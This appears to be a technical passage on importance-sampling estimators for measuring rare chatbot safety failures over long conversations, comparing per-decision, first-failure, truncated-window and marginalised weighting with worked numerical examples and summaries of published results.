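The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed and that the sample gives a good standard error. Sak, Hörmann and Leydold (2010), in *Better Confidence Intervals for Importance Sampling*, warn that this interval is not robust for highly skewed distributions, which heavy-tailed weights often produce. The estimate and its standard error also depend on the same few conversations, so when the sample misses them, the interval is both too low and too short.

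The nominal 95% interval for the mean weight of 1,000 fifty-turn conversations contains the true value, which is 1, in only about 18% of runs. These are mainly runs where the sample includes a conversation with at most 12 pressing turns.

The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed one and measures how much the estimate varies, doesn't solve this problem because it can only reuse conversations already in that sample. In the representative fifty-turn sample, the heaviest conversation has a weight of about 60. For the mean weight to reach 1, a resample would typically have to include that conversation about 16 times, but on average a resample includes it once.

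The health-coaching study resampled whole sessions, which is the right unit because turns within a session are related. But it had only 23 sessions and didn't report an effective sample size. Its intervals show how the estimate varies among those sessions but can't account for kinds of session the pilot never recorded.

### Testing the sample with real conversations

A few conversations from the target can reveal a collapse that isn't visible in the sample. Beh and colleagues' convergence condition, applied to failures, requires the weight of a typical real failure to be small compared with $nP(A)$, the expected total weight of the failures in the sample. So if the reviewer has a real failing conversation, such as a logged incident, and can calculate its weight, they can compare it with the total weight of the sampled failures, $\sum_i W_i f_i$. If the incident outweighs all the sampled failures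 together, the estimate has probably collapsed.

The same comparison can be made between the weights of ordinary conversations and the total of all the weights in the sample. In the representative fifty-turn sample, that total is about 119. Since 58% of real conversations weigh more than 15,000, five real conversations chosen at random would include at least one that heavy 99% of the time. The comparison using failures is less reliable, because the incidents that people notice and log may not be typical of the failures that occur.

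## Weighting each failure only by the turns before it

If a model fails at turn 3 of a fifty-turn conversation, the full weight on that failure also includes the ratios of the 47 later turns. Those turns cannot affect the failure, so their ratios add variance without correcting anything. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) introduced per-decision weighting, which leaves these ratios out.

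### The two estimators

Let $f_t$ be 1 if the reply at turn $t$ is a failure and 0 if it is not, and suppose the quantity of interest is the average number of failing replies in $T$ turns. From one sampled conversation, full weighting and per-decision weighting give

$$\hat v_{\text{full}} = W_T \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t, \qquad \hat v_{\text{PD}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} W_t f_t,$$

and the estimate is the average over all $n$ conversations. To see that both have the same expected value, take a single turn $t$ and split the full weight into the part up to $t$ and the part after it:

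$$\mathbb{E}_q[W_T f_t] = \mathbb{E}_q\big[W_t f_t\; \mathbb{E}_q[\rho_{t+1}\cdots\rho_T \mid h_t]\big] = \mathbb{E}_q[W_t f_t].$$

The inner expectation is 1 because each ratio has mean 1 given the history before it. Averaging over the last turn removes $\rho_T$, then averaging over the turn before it removes $\rho_{T-1}$, and so on back to $\rho_{t+1}$. Precup and colleagues state the result for Markov environments, but the argument requires only that $h_t$ determines whether turn $t$ was a failure.

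Per-decision weighting also requires less coverage. If a simulator can't produce some of what real users write late in a conversation, the later ratios average less than 1, and full weighting underestimates early failures as well as late ones. Per-decision weighting still gives an unbiased estimate of the early failures.

In the running example, suppose each reply fails with probability 1%, whatever the user does, so a 20-turn conversation has 0.2 failures on average. The second moment of the estimate from one conversation is about 112 with full weights and about 19 with per-decision weights.

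### Why the variance can go up

In *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning*, Rowland, Borsa and colleagues (2019) prove that $W_t f_t$ never has a larger variance than $W_T f_t$. This result applies to single terms. The estimate is a sum of such terms, and its variance also depends on how they vary together, so per-decision weighting is not guaranteed to reduce it. Textbooks and papers often present the reduction as automatic. *Reinforcement Learning* introduces per-decision weighting as a way to reduce the variance, and *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) calls it a lower-variance version of importance sampling.

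Liu and colleagues constructed small examples in which the sum gets worse. One example has two steps. At each step, the sampling policy chooses action A or B with equal probability, while the target policy chooses A with probability 0.6, so the ratio is 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The first step always has outcome 1, and the second has outcome 1 only after B. The true average total is 1.4.

| Actions | Total outcome | Full weighting | Per-decision weighting |
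|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| A, B | 2 | 1.92 | 2.16 |
| B, A | 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| B, B | 2 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Mean | | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Variance | | 0.12 | 0.2448 |

Per-decision weighting doubles the variance here. The second outcome has the weight $W_2$ under both methods, and its term has variance 0.1728 either way. The first outcome's term does improve, from 0.0816 to 0.04. But the covariance between the two terms goes from −0.0672 to +0.016, and it counts twice:

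$$0.0816 + 0.1728 - 2(0.0672) = 0.12, \qquad 0.04 + 0.1728 + 2(0.016) = 0.2448.$$

The negative covariance was useful because it evened out the weighted totals. Under full weighting, the second ratio is low (0.8) when the second outcome raises the total and high (1.2) when it doesn't. Per-decision weighting removes that ratio from the first outcome, which eliminates most of this evening effect.

Precup and colleagues had already found mixed results when they compared several methods on 100 randomly generated problems. Their target policy chose the first of two actions 80% of the time. When the sampling policy chose both actions equally often, the ratios were 1.6 and 0.4, as in the running example, and per-decision weighting was relatively efficient in the long run. When the sampling policy chose the first action only 20% of the time, the ratios were 4 and 0.25, which makes $M$ equal to 3.25,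 and per-decision weighting was relatively slow.

To their surprise, a normalised version did fairly badly in both cases. It divides the sum of the weighted outcomes over all turns by the sum of the weights over all turns. If every outcome is 1 and there is no discounting, this formula returns 1 however long the episode is, so it measures an average per turn rather than a total. That may account for some of the error. *Bootstrapping with Models* avoids the problem by normalising each turn separately, dividing $W_t$ by the sum of all the sampled conversations' weights at turn $t$. This version is the better choice for an analyst who wants normalised per-decision weights.

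### When a reduction is guaranteed

Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues gives a sufficient condition. Per-decision weighting has no more variance than full weighting if $W_k$ and $W_k f_t$ are positively correlated for every $t \le k \le T$, from any starting state. For yes-or-no failures the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_q(W_k, W_k f_t) = P(f_t = 1)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_p[W_k \mid f_t = 1] - 1\big),$$

where $P$ is the probability under $p$. So the condition is that real conversations which fail at turn $t$ have an average weight above 1. Liu and colleagues expect it to hold in many applications, since the outcome there is a reward and a good target policy tends to favour trajectories with high rewards.

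The condition is awkward for safety estimation, because reweighting beats direct sampling only when real failures have an average weight below 1. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the simulators most useful for estimating rare failures.

The condition isn't necessary. Suppose that in the running example the model fails whenever the user presses, and we count failures over two turns. Failing conversations then have low weights, so the condition does not hold, but the variance still falls from 0.0704 to 0.0608. Glasserman (1993), in *Stochastic monotonicity and conditional Monte Carlo for likelihood ratios*, had earlier found related conditions for simulations in general. Roughly, the variance is guaranteed to fall if the parts of the process tend to rise together and both the outcome and the likelihood ratio rise with them. For a given pilot sample, computing both estimates and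 comparing their variances is easier than verifying either condition, provided the weights have not already collapsed.

### Long conversations

Per-decision weighting does not usually remove the exponential growth, because a failure at the last turn still has the full weight. Theorem 5 of Liu and colleagues makes this precise, under the same assumptions as their exponential bound for full weights. Let $v_t$ be the average outcome at turn $t$ under the target, $v$ the true total, and $\gamma \le 1$ a discount factor that multiplies the outcome at turn $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$. Beyond some length $T_0$,

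$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat v_{\text{PD}}) \ge \sum_{t=T_0}^{T} \frac{\gamma^{2t-2}\, v_t^2}{4}\exp\!\left(\frac{t\,c^2}{8\,c_1^2\,\|B\|_\infty}\right) - v^2.$$

Each term is the product of the exponential, which grows with $t$, and the factor $\gamma^{2t-2}v_t^2$, which may shrink. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 and $v_t$ does not decay exponentially, the variance grows exponentially. This happens, for example, when a model has a constant chance of failing at each turn and there is no discounting.

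The variance is at most of order $T^2$ if $U\gamma \le 1$, where $U$ is the largest possible per-turn ratio. In the running example $U$ is 1.6, so $\gamma$ could be no higher than 0.625. The theorem also has an upper bound in terms of the second moment,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat v_{\text{PD}}) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T} M^t\gamma^{2t-2} - v^2,$$

which relaxes the requirement. The sum stays bounded whenever $\gamma^2 M < 1$, or $\gamma$ below about 0.857. Without discounting, failures would have to become rarer very quickly. It is enough for their probability to fall by more than 37.5% from each turn to the next, which would be an odd property for a chatbot to have.

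*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) also proves that the per-decision error can grow exponentially, and mentions dialogue systems that need dozens of responses as a case where this matters. It finds an exception for policies built from multi-step routines. If $p$ and $q$ differ only in which routine they choose, and each routine lasts at least five turns, a fifty-turn conversation has at most ten ratios to multiply. To use this, an evaluator would have to know which routine each user was following.

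### Weighting up to the first failure

Safety evaluators more often ask whether a failure occurs at all by turn $T$ than how many occur. For that question the covariance problem disappears. Let $S$ be the turn of the first failure. The estimate weights each failing conversation by its ratios up to that turn and ignores everything afterwards:

$$\hat F_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W^{(i)}_{S_i}\,\mathbf{1}\{S_i \le T\}.$$

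Take a conversation that has just failed for the first time, at turn $S \le T$. Its history up to that point fixes both the outcome and $W_S$, and the remaining ratios average 1. If the conversation reaches turn $T$ without failing, both versions of the estimate are zero. So with $H$ for the history up to the first failure, or up to turn $T$ if there is none,

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[W_T\,\mathbf{1}\{S\le T\} \mid H\big] = W_S\,\mathbf{1}\{S \le T\}.$$

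The first-failure estimate is thus a conditional expectation of the fully weighted one. Its mean is the same, and the law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_q\big(W_T\mathbf{1}\{S\le T\}\big) = \mathrm{Var}_q\big(W_S\mathbf{1}\{S\le T\}\big) + \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{S\le T\}\,W_S^2\,\mathrm{Var}_q\!\left(\tfrac{W_T}{W_S}\,\Big|\,H\right)\right].$$

The last term can't be negative, so the variance never goes up, whether or not the simulator favours failures. Rowland and colleagues show more generally that one may replace the weight with its average given any part of the trajectory that determines the outcome.

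If $f_t$ marks a *first* failure at turn $t$, the counterexample doesn't apply, because a conversation can have only one first failure. The per-decision sum then has at most one nonzero term and equals $W_S$. The product of two different terms is always zero under both weightings, so the covariances are identical and only the variances of the individual terms change.

Statisticians have used this kind of weight for decades. *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests* (Siegmund, 1976) uses the likelihood ratio up to the moment of exit to estimate probabilities like the one in the random-walk example. Engineers who simulate reliable systems estimate how likely a system is to fail for the first time before a given date, which is almost the same question a safety evaluator asks. *Techniques for Fast Simulation of Models of Highly Dependable Systems* (Nicola, Shahabuddin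 and Nakayama, 2001) describes simulations that make component failures more likely until the system fails and then return to the original probabilities, which makes every later ratio 1. In a chat, the evaluator can end the simulation at the first failure, which saves the computation for the remaining turns.

Rowland and colleagues show that replacing the weight with its average given the outcome alone gives the lowest variance. For a yes-or-no failure, that average is the failure rate under $p$ divided by the failure rate under $q$, so computing it requires the failure rate under $p$, which is the quantity being estimated. Liu and colleagues prove that estimating the average from the same sample by linear regression gives exactly the fully weighted estimate, so this doesn't reduce the variance either.

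### What the running example gains

Suppose again that each reply has a 1% chance of failing, unrelated to pressing. The probability of at least one failure in 20 turns is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18.2%. Because failure is unrelated to the weights, the second moment with full weights is

$$0.182 \times 1.36^{20} \approx 85.$$

With first-failure weights, a conversation that first fails at turn $s$ contributes $1.36^s$ on average:

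$$\sum_{s=1}^{20} 0.01 \times 0.99^{s-1} \times 1.36^{s} \approx 15.$$

Reaching a 10% relative error then takes about 45,000 simulated conversations, compared with 257,000 for full weights. Direct sampling would need about 450, so the saving matters only to someone who has only logs. It is equivalent to shortening the history by five or six turns. For rare failures spread evenly over a long conversation, the second moment falls by a factor of roughly $T(M-1)/M$. This factor grows linearly with $T$, while the second moment grows exponentially.

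The gain is much larger for failures that depend on the opening turns. In the earlier example of a model that fails when the user presses three times at the start, first-failure weights stop at turn 3, so they keep the eighteenfold advantage over direct sampling however long the conversation runs.

### Late failures and verdicts on the whole conversation

How much the method helps depends mainly on when the failures come. The table compares three models that have nearly the same chance of failing within 20 turns and whose failures are unrelated to pressing.

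| Chance of failure per turn | Failure rate by turn 20 | Second moment, full weights | Second moment, first-failure weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% in turns 1–5, then none | 18.5% | 87 | 0.5 |
| 1% in every turn | 18.2% | 85 | 15 |
| None until turn 15, then 4% | 18.5% | 87 | 50 |

The second moment falls by a factor of more than 170 if the failures come early, but by a factor of only 1.7 if they come in the last five turns. The third row is what we would expect from a model whose safeguards weaken over a long chat, and such weakening is often the reason for studying long chats.

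The method also keeps the ratio for every turn before the failure, whether or not that turn contributed to it. Suppose the model fails only when the user presses, and then 5% of the time, so the failure rate among real users is again 1% per turn. The simulator now makes failures more common, and the first-failure second moment over 20 turns drops to about 5, compared with 0.18 for direct sampling. Most of the excess comes from earlier turns that had no part in the failure, and removing their ratios requires a different method.

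This weighting has no advantage when the failure is a property of the whole conversation, such as whether the user leaves with a false belief, because the outcome isn't determined until the last turn and the weight has to include all $T$ ratios. The same problem arises less obviously when a judge, human or model, reads the complete transcript and then marks the turn at which the failure occurred. If the judge marks turn 5 as a failure because of something in turn 12, the history up to turn 5 doesn't determine the outcome, and dropping the later ratios biases the estimate.

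The evaluator can avoid this by showing the judge only the history up to each turn. A 20-turn conversation then needs 20 verdicts instead of one, and false alarms accumulate. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns would flag about 2% of harmless 20-turn conversations, which is far too many if the true failure rate is one in a thousand.

### Discounting later turns

Since a small enough $\gamma$ stops the exponential growth, it is tempting to discount. In reinforcement learning this is often harmless, because the discount is already part of the objective. In a safety estimate it replaces the failure rate with another quantity. Applied to first failures, discounting gives

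$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}P(S=t),$$

which is the probability of a failure in conversations that continue after each turn with probability $\gamma$, up to a maximum of $T$ turns. With $\gamma = 0.85$ and no maximum, those conversations would last 6.7 turns on average.

For the model that fails 1% of the time at every turn, this choice of $\gamma$ reduces the second moment from 15 to 0.21, but it also lowers the quantity being estimated from 18.2% to 6.1%. The distortion is worse when comparing models that fail at different times. Two models in the table have a failure rate of 18.5%, but the discounted rate is 13.9% for the one that fails early and 1.2% for the one that fails late. A reader who saw only the discounted rates would conclude that the late-failing model was more than ten times safer, although both fail equally often within 20 turns.

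Reporting $\hat F_t$ with its standard error for every $t$ up to $T$ is a better way to handle the later turns. The estimate never decreases with $t$, because each failing conversation adds its weight once, at the turn where it fails. For 10,000 conversations and a 1% chance of failure per turn, the true relative standard error is 9% at ten turns, 21% at twenty and 66% at thirty. With full weights it would be 15%, 51% and 197%.

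## Weighting by recent turns or by a summary of the conversation

Even with per-decision weighting, the weight on a failure at turn 50 is a product of fifty factors. To shorten that product, an analyst has to assume that part of the earlier conversation no longer affects the outcome. The weight can then cover only the most recent turns, or depend only on a summary of the conversation, such as its current topic.

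"Truncation" can mean several things here. If the analyst ends each conversation at turn $k$, the estimate is unbiased for failures in the first $k$ turns but doesn't cover later ones. Weighting each outcome by only the latest ratios still counts late failures, but the early part of each conversation still follows $q$'s distribution. Clipping keeps all the turns and lowers any weight above a cap $c$ to $c$.

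Clipping limits the variance however long the conversation is, because the second moment of a clipped weight can't exceed $c$. But it also lowers the estimate. With a cap of 50 on the fifty-turn weights of the running example, the average weight is 0.13 instead of 1, so a 1% failure rate unrelated to pressing would appear as about 0.13%. Applying the same cap to each turn's ratio separately would change nothing, because no ratio in the running example exceeds 1.6. The second moment of the product would still be 4.75 million.

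### Keeping the most recent ratios

In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, Hu and Wager (2023) analyse weighting by recent ratios, which they call partial-history importance weighting. One of their motivating cases is a health app that doesn't record users' moods, although mood affects how people respond. They model this as a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the next step depends only on the current state and action, but the analyst can't see all of the state. In a chat, the hidden part might be the user's patience.

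Their estimator multiplies the outcome at turn $t$ by the ratios of that turn and the $k$ turns before it, then averages over turns and conversations:

$$\hat V_k = \frac{1}{n(T-k)}\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_{t-k}^{(i)}\cdots\rho_{t}^{(i)}\, f_t^{(i)}.$$

With $k=0$, only the current turn's ratio remains. The average weighted outcome at turn $t$ is the failure rate in conversations that follow $q$ at first and switch to $p$ for the last $k+1$ turns. The bias is therefore the effect, at turn $t$, of drawing the earlier turns from $q$ instead of $p$.

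Hu and Wager estimate the long-run failure rate per turn, not the probability of at least one failure by turn $T$. An analyst could estimate that probability by adding up the estimated rates of first failures at each turn. However, whether a conversation has avoided failure until turn $t$ depends on its early turns, so dropping those turns' ratios is harder to justify.

Two assumptions limit the error. Under the mixing assumption, if the same policy runs from two different starting points, each step multiplies the total variation distance between the resulting state distributions by at most $e^{-1/t_0}$, where $t_0$ is the mixing time. (Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) After $k$ steps, at most $e^{-k/t_0}$ of the original distance remains, so for outcomes between 0 and 1 the bias is at most $2e^{-k/t_0}$.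 Under the overlap assumption, no per-turn ratio exceeds some limit $e^{\zeta}$, so $M$, the average ratio under $p$, can't exceed it either. In the running example, $e^{\zeta}$ is 1.6 and $M$ is 1.36.

For outcomes between 0 and 1, their bound on the mean squared error is essentially

$$4e^{-2k/t_0} + \frac{3e^{\zeta k}}{n(T-k)} + \frac{4}{n(T-k)}\cdot\frac{e^{-k/t_0}}{1-e^{-1/t_0}}.$$

The first term is the squared bias and the other two are variance, of which only the middle term grows with $k$. If users differ permanently from one another, generalising from the sampled users to the population adds at most $1/n$. Setting the first two terms equal, and treating $T-k$ as $T$, gives

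$$k = \frac{t_0}{t_0\zeta+2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{4nT}{3}\right).$$

The best window thus grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Conversation length affects it only by changing the total number of turns.

### A window for the running example

To illustrate the trade-off numerically, we give the model in the running example a memory with a mixing time of 5 turns. Its safeguards are either weakened or intact. At each turn, they have an 18% chance of updating to match the user's latest message, becoming weakened if the user pressed and intact otherwise. If they don't update, they stay as they were. The model fails in 5% of its replies while the safeguards are weakened and never while they are intact.

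Late in a conversation, the safeguards are weakened 20% of the time with real users and 50% of the time with simulated ones. The failure rates are therefore 1% and 2.5%. If the analyst keeps the ratios of the current turn and the $k$ turns before it, the estimate averages

$$1\% \times \left(1 + 1.5\,e^{-(k+1)/5}\right).$$

The table shows the errors in estimating the failure rate at turn 50 from 10,000 simulated conversations, as percentages of the true rate. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

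| Earlier turns kept ($k$) | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.23% | 123% | 17% | 124% |
| 4 | 1.55% | 55% | 23% | 60% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 25% | 32% | 41% |
| 13 | 1.09% | 9% | 56% | 57% |
| 19 | 1.03% | 3% | 125% | 125% |
| 49 (all) | 1.00% | 0% | 11,800% | 11,800% |

The best choice is $k = 8$. With a million conversations it would be $k = 15$, with a total error of about 10%. Ten thousand real conversations would give the same precision without any weights, so truncated weighting is worthwhile here only for someone who can't collect those conversations.

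Replacing $e^{\zeta}$ with $M = 1.36$ in the formula for $k$, with 10,000 outcomes, gives $k = 13$. This window is too long because the formula balances worst-case bounds rather than actual errors. The worst-case bias is especially uninformative for rare failures. At $k = 8$, it is 40 percentage points, even though the failure rate is 1%. Guaranteeing a bias below a tenth of a percentage point would take a window of about 38 earlier turns, which would raise the second moment of the weights to about 160,000.

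### Choosing the window from the data

Analysts seldom know the mixing time, so Hu and Wager choose $k$ by Lepski's method, a general procedure for balancing bias against variance. The method calculates an interval around the estimate for each $k$, by default one standard error either way. It starts from the largest $k$ and shortens the window while all the intervals so far share at least one value, then selects the last $k$ for which they do.

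In the example above, if every estimate equaled its average, this method would choose $k = 3$. The estimate there is 1.67%, and the total error is about 71%, compared with 41% at the best $k$. The method allows this much bias because the intervals for long windows are wide enough to include it.

A collapsed sample could cause the opposite mistake. The estimates for the longest windows would then usually be too low, with small error bars, as with full weights. Their intervals might not overlap with those of shorter, more reliable windows, and the method would stop at a large $k$. So it makes sense to start the search at the longest window whose weights still have a reasonable effective sample size.

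Hu and Wager tested the estimator in two simulations, each with 100 to 900 simulated people. The first was a process with one visible and one hidden binary variable, which ran for 300 steps. Every ratio was 0 or 2, so $M$ was 2. The error fell and then rose as $k$ increased, and the best $k$ rose from 3 to 5 as the number of people grew. Lepski's method most often chose 2 in the smaller samples and 3 or 4 in the larger ones.

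The second simulation imitated ten days of hourly data from people with type 1 diabetes. The logged policy gave insulin at random 30% of the time, and the target policy gave it whenever blood glucose reached 125. What people ate was hidden. Glucose carries over strongly from one hour to the next, and the best windows were correspondingly longer, with $k$ from 8 to 11, though still short compared with the 240 hours of data.

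### How slowly the error falls

With the best $k$, Hu and Wager's bound on the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to

$$(nT)^{-2/(t_0\zeta+2)}.$$

In the running example with $t_0 = 5$, the exponent is −0.46, while the exponent for ordinary averaging is −1. Cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth therefore takes about 22,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for ordinary averaging. With a mixing time of 20 turns, the same reduction takes about 250 billion times as much data.

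No other estimator can guarantee a faster rate under the same assumptions. Hu and Wager prove this with a process that resembles gradual pressure on a chatbot. A hidden state has $Q$ levels. One action usually moves the state up one level but sometimes returns it to the bottom, and the other action always returns it to the bottom. The target policy always takes the first action, while the logged policy takes it only some of the time. The proof uses two versions of this process that differ only in the average outcome at the top level.

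Suppose the logged policy climbs half the time, the ladder has 11 rungs and the mixing time is 5. The target policy then spends 13.5% of its time on the top rung, while the logged policy spends 0.013%. The logs therefore contain almost no evidence about which version is true, although the answer matters a great deal for the target policy. The same problem would arise if a model's safeguards failed only after ten uninterrupted pushes and the logs came from users who rarely persist.

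For processes like this ladder, which can return to a fixed starting state at any step, Hu and Wager show that observing the state improves the exponent to $-2/(t_0\zeta+1)$, or to −1 if $t_0\zeta$ is at most 1. In the running example with $t_0=5$, the exponent would be −0.60 instead of −0.46.

### Testing which ratios to drop

*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* gives an exact formula for the bias from dropping ratios. Split the weight at turn $t$ into a product $A$ of the ratios to drop and a product $B$ of the ratios to keep. If $A$ averages 1, as a product of early ratios does, then

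$$\mathbb{E}_q[A B f_t] = \mathbb{E}_q[B f_t] + \mathrm{Cov}_q(A, B f_t).$$

The left side is the true failure rate, so the covariance is the whole error. In the example with a memory, the covariance at $k=8$ is −0.25 percentage points. It is negative because conversations with large early weights have little early pressing and so fail less often.

The paper turns this into an algorithm called Incremental Importance Sampling. For each turn, the algorithm estimates the squared covariance and the variance for every possible number of recent ratios, then uses the number with the smallest sum. Given enough data, it settles on a choice without bias. In a test process made up of fifty nearly independent episodes, its mean squared error was about a tenth that of the other importance-sampling estimators, and at some sample sizes about a hundredth that of the unnormalised ones. The test process was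 designed to have the properties that the algorithm exploits, so the size of the gain may not carry over to conversations.

The test is also less reliable when $A$ contains many ratios, which is when it is most needed. The sample covariance is the average of $ABf_t$ minus the product of the averages of $A$ and $Bf_t$. If $A$ contains forty ratios, a typical sample misses the conversations in which $A$ is large. Both terms are then too small, and the estimated covariance usually is too. The algorithm may therefore treat early turns as irrelevant because the sample contains too little evidence about them.

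The structure of the task sometimes justifies dropping ratios without a statistical test. The paper gives two examples involving multi-step routines. If $p$ and $q$ choose routines with the same probabilities and differ only inside one of them, only the ratios from that routine remain. If a routine always ends with the same distribution of states under $p$ and $q$, the analyst can drop every ratio up to that point without biasing estimates of what happens afterwards.

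The paper's test case is a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger at a random place. The pick-up resets the taxi's location to the same distribution under both policies, and splitting each trip at the pick-up cut the mean squared error about tenfold. Clearing a chatbot's context might serve as a similar reset, but a user who was frustrated beforehand is still frustrated afterwards. The reset is therefore complete only if real and simulated users reach it in the same condition.

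Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, choose which ratios to drop by state rather than by age. They drop the ratio at every visit to a "negligible" state, where the choice of action has little effect on the result. They point out that a cut-off by position can be unnatural, because the tenth decision in one trajectory may have nothing to do with the tenth in another. They find negligible states either by the covariance test or by fitting a model of the process and comparing the predicted results of different actions. Their upper bound on the variance grows exponentially with the number of visits to the remaining states, not with the total length of the trajectory.

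If only ten of fifty turns in a chat concern a sensitive subject, keeping just the ratios from those ten turns would reduce the second moment in the running example from 4.75 million to 22. This works only if the other forty turns have little effect on whether the sensitive subject comes up and how the model then responds.

### Single-turn weights in a health-coaching pilot

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* applies the shortest possible window, $k = 0$, to real conversations. Seven students talked to an LLM health coach and rated 280 of its 350 replies. The study estimated how four policies for using tools, such as web search, would have performed. It weighted each reply by the ratio for that turn's choices of tool and style, with the ratio clipped at 50.

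Always using a tool had the highest estimated total value, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for never using one. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using tools lowered the estimated satisfaction score by 1.44 standard units. The study divided seven people into four such groups, so at least one group had no more than one member.

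The logs show why the study did not claim that its long-run values were unbiased. Average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from turn 15 on. The share of turns with tools peaked at 70% in turns 5 to 10 and was 26% from turn 15 on. A coach that always used tools would have produced different late conversations from those in the logs, and a single-turn weight doesn't correct for that. The correlation between one rating and the next was low (0.10), which is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't measure how earlier choices of tool and style affect later ratings, and the bias depends on that effect.

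### Replacing the product with a ratio of frequencies

Another way to avoid the long product is to compare how often $p$ and $q$ reach the present situation, by whatever route. Let $s_t$ be a summary of the conversation at turn $t$, and let $d_t^p(s)$ and $d_t^q(s)$ be the probabilities of summary $s$ under $p$ and $q$. Liu and colleagues prove the result behind this approach, which in the present notation is

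$$\mathbb{E}_q[W_t \mid s_t] = \frac{d_t^p(s_t)}{d_t^q(s_t)}.$$

The right side is the marginalised ratio, which averages the weights of all the histories that lead to the same summary. If the probability of failure depends on the history only through $s_t$, replacing $W_t$ with this average leaves the expected estimate unchanged.

In the example with a memory, the summary could be the state of the safeguards. At turn 50, its marginalised ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when the safeguards are weakened and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when they are intact. All failures happen while they are weakened, so each failure has a weight of 0.4. With 10,000 conversations, the standard error is about 6% of the true rate, lower than the 41% total error of the best window and the 10% error of direct sampling. However, the analyst would have to observe the state of the safeguards and know both frequencies in each ratio.

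Xie and colleagues estimate these frequencies one turn at a time, starting with the distribution of states at the first turn. For each later turn, they estimate how often $p$ would move from one state to another by counting the moves in the logs, each weighted by a single per-turn ratio. Multiplying these transition frequencies through the conversation gives the distribution at every turn without multiplying one conversation's ratios together. The mean squared error is at most proportional to $T^3/n$ when outcomes add up over $T$ turns. If the total outcome has a fixed maximum, as with one yes-or-no failure, the required sample grows only in proportion to $T$. The guarantee requires the logs to contain every relevant state often enough, so the number of states has to be small.

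Liu and colleagues show that, with exact ratios, the variance of the summed outcome is of order $T^2$, provided that the per-turn ratios and the ratios of state frequencies are bounded and the frequencies satisfy a continuity condition. A sum of $T$ outcomes can be as large as $T$, so the variance of the average per turn doesn't grow with $T$. If the ratios are estimates with mean squared error $\varepsilon_w$, the bound on the mean squared error of the summed outcome becomes proportional to $T^2(1+\varepsilon_w)$.

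Marginalised ratios are not always better in short conversations. In the two-step example where per-decision weighting raised the variance from 0.12 to 0.2448, exact marginalised ratios give a variance of 0.2. In another two-step example from Liu and colleagues, they have the highest variance, at 0.32, compared with 0.2304 for full weights and 0.2688 for per-decision weights. As with per-decision weighting, the cause is the covariance between outcomes at different turns.

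### ENIGMA

*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* applies marginalised ratios to chatbots with a method called ENIGMA. It trains a neural network, built on the pretrained language model RoBERTa, to output the ratio for any point in a conversation. Training doesn't require the reply probabilities of the agents that produced the data. Instead, the network is trained to make the weighted conversations consistent with the target agent, so that the weighted frequency of arriving in each state matches the frequency of leaving it when the target agent writes the replies. Because the underlying theory applies to processes that never end, ENIGMA pads conversations to the same length and links the end of each to the start of another. It also divides by the sum of the ratios, and without this step its estimates failed to approach the true scores.

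The first test used 24 agents that sold flight tickets. Twenty people held 100 conversations with each agent and scored them. ENIGMA predicted each agent's average score from conversations with the other 23. Over three kinds of score, the average correlation with the human results was 0.96. Self-play, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, reached 0.73. When only the better agents were included, the correlation was 0.89 for ENIGMA and 0.37 for self-play.

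The second test covered 29 casual-chat agents and ten measures of conversation quality. ENIGMA's average correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.59 for self-play. It fell to 0.73 with a tenth of the data, and to 0.65 when data from agents similar to the target was removed.

Correlation is too weak a standard for a safety estimate, because estimates that were one tenth of the true value for every agent would still correlate perfectly with the truth. The tests also covered only average scores, to which every conversation contributes, rather than failures that appear in one conversation in thousands.

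ENIGMA defines the state as the entire conversation so far, so only one sequence of turns leads to each state and there are no other routes to average over. If one agent produced all the data, the exact marginalised ratio is the full product $W_t$, with all its variance. ENIGMA's practical advantage must therefore come from approximation. The network gives similar transcripts similar ratios, and a training penalty discourages extreme ratios. This may work well, but the order-$T^2$ result doesn't guarantee it, because that result assumes that ratios of state frequencies stay bounded as conversations get longer.

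### When early turns still matter

All these methods assume that a window or summary contains whatever the next turn depends on. Hu and Wager's theorems, for example, require both policies to choose actions from the current observation alone. But a language model reads its whole transcript, and some products also keep notes from earlier sessions. Software that passes only the last ten turns to the model limits the model's direct access to older text, but a summary may preserve that content, and the user still remembers it.

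Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, prove that this difficulty applies to all "model-free" methods, which look up the target policy's action probabilities only for histories in the logs. Importance sampling, marginalised ratios and ENIGMA all fit this definition. If the target policy may depend on the whole history, no such method can guarantee accuracy with a sample that grows only polynomially with the history's length. This holds even if the logged policy has no memory and each observation reveals a good deal about the hidden state. In their counterexample, there is only one possible state until the last step, so histories differ only in past actions. The target policy can still depend on those actions, and the logs contain very few of the possible histories.

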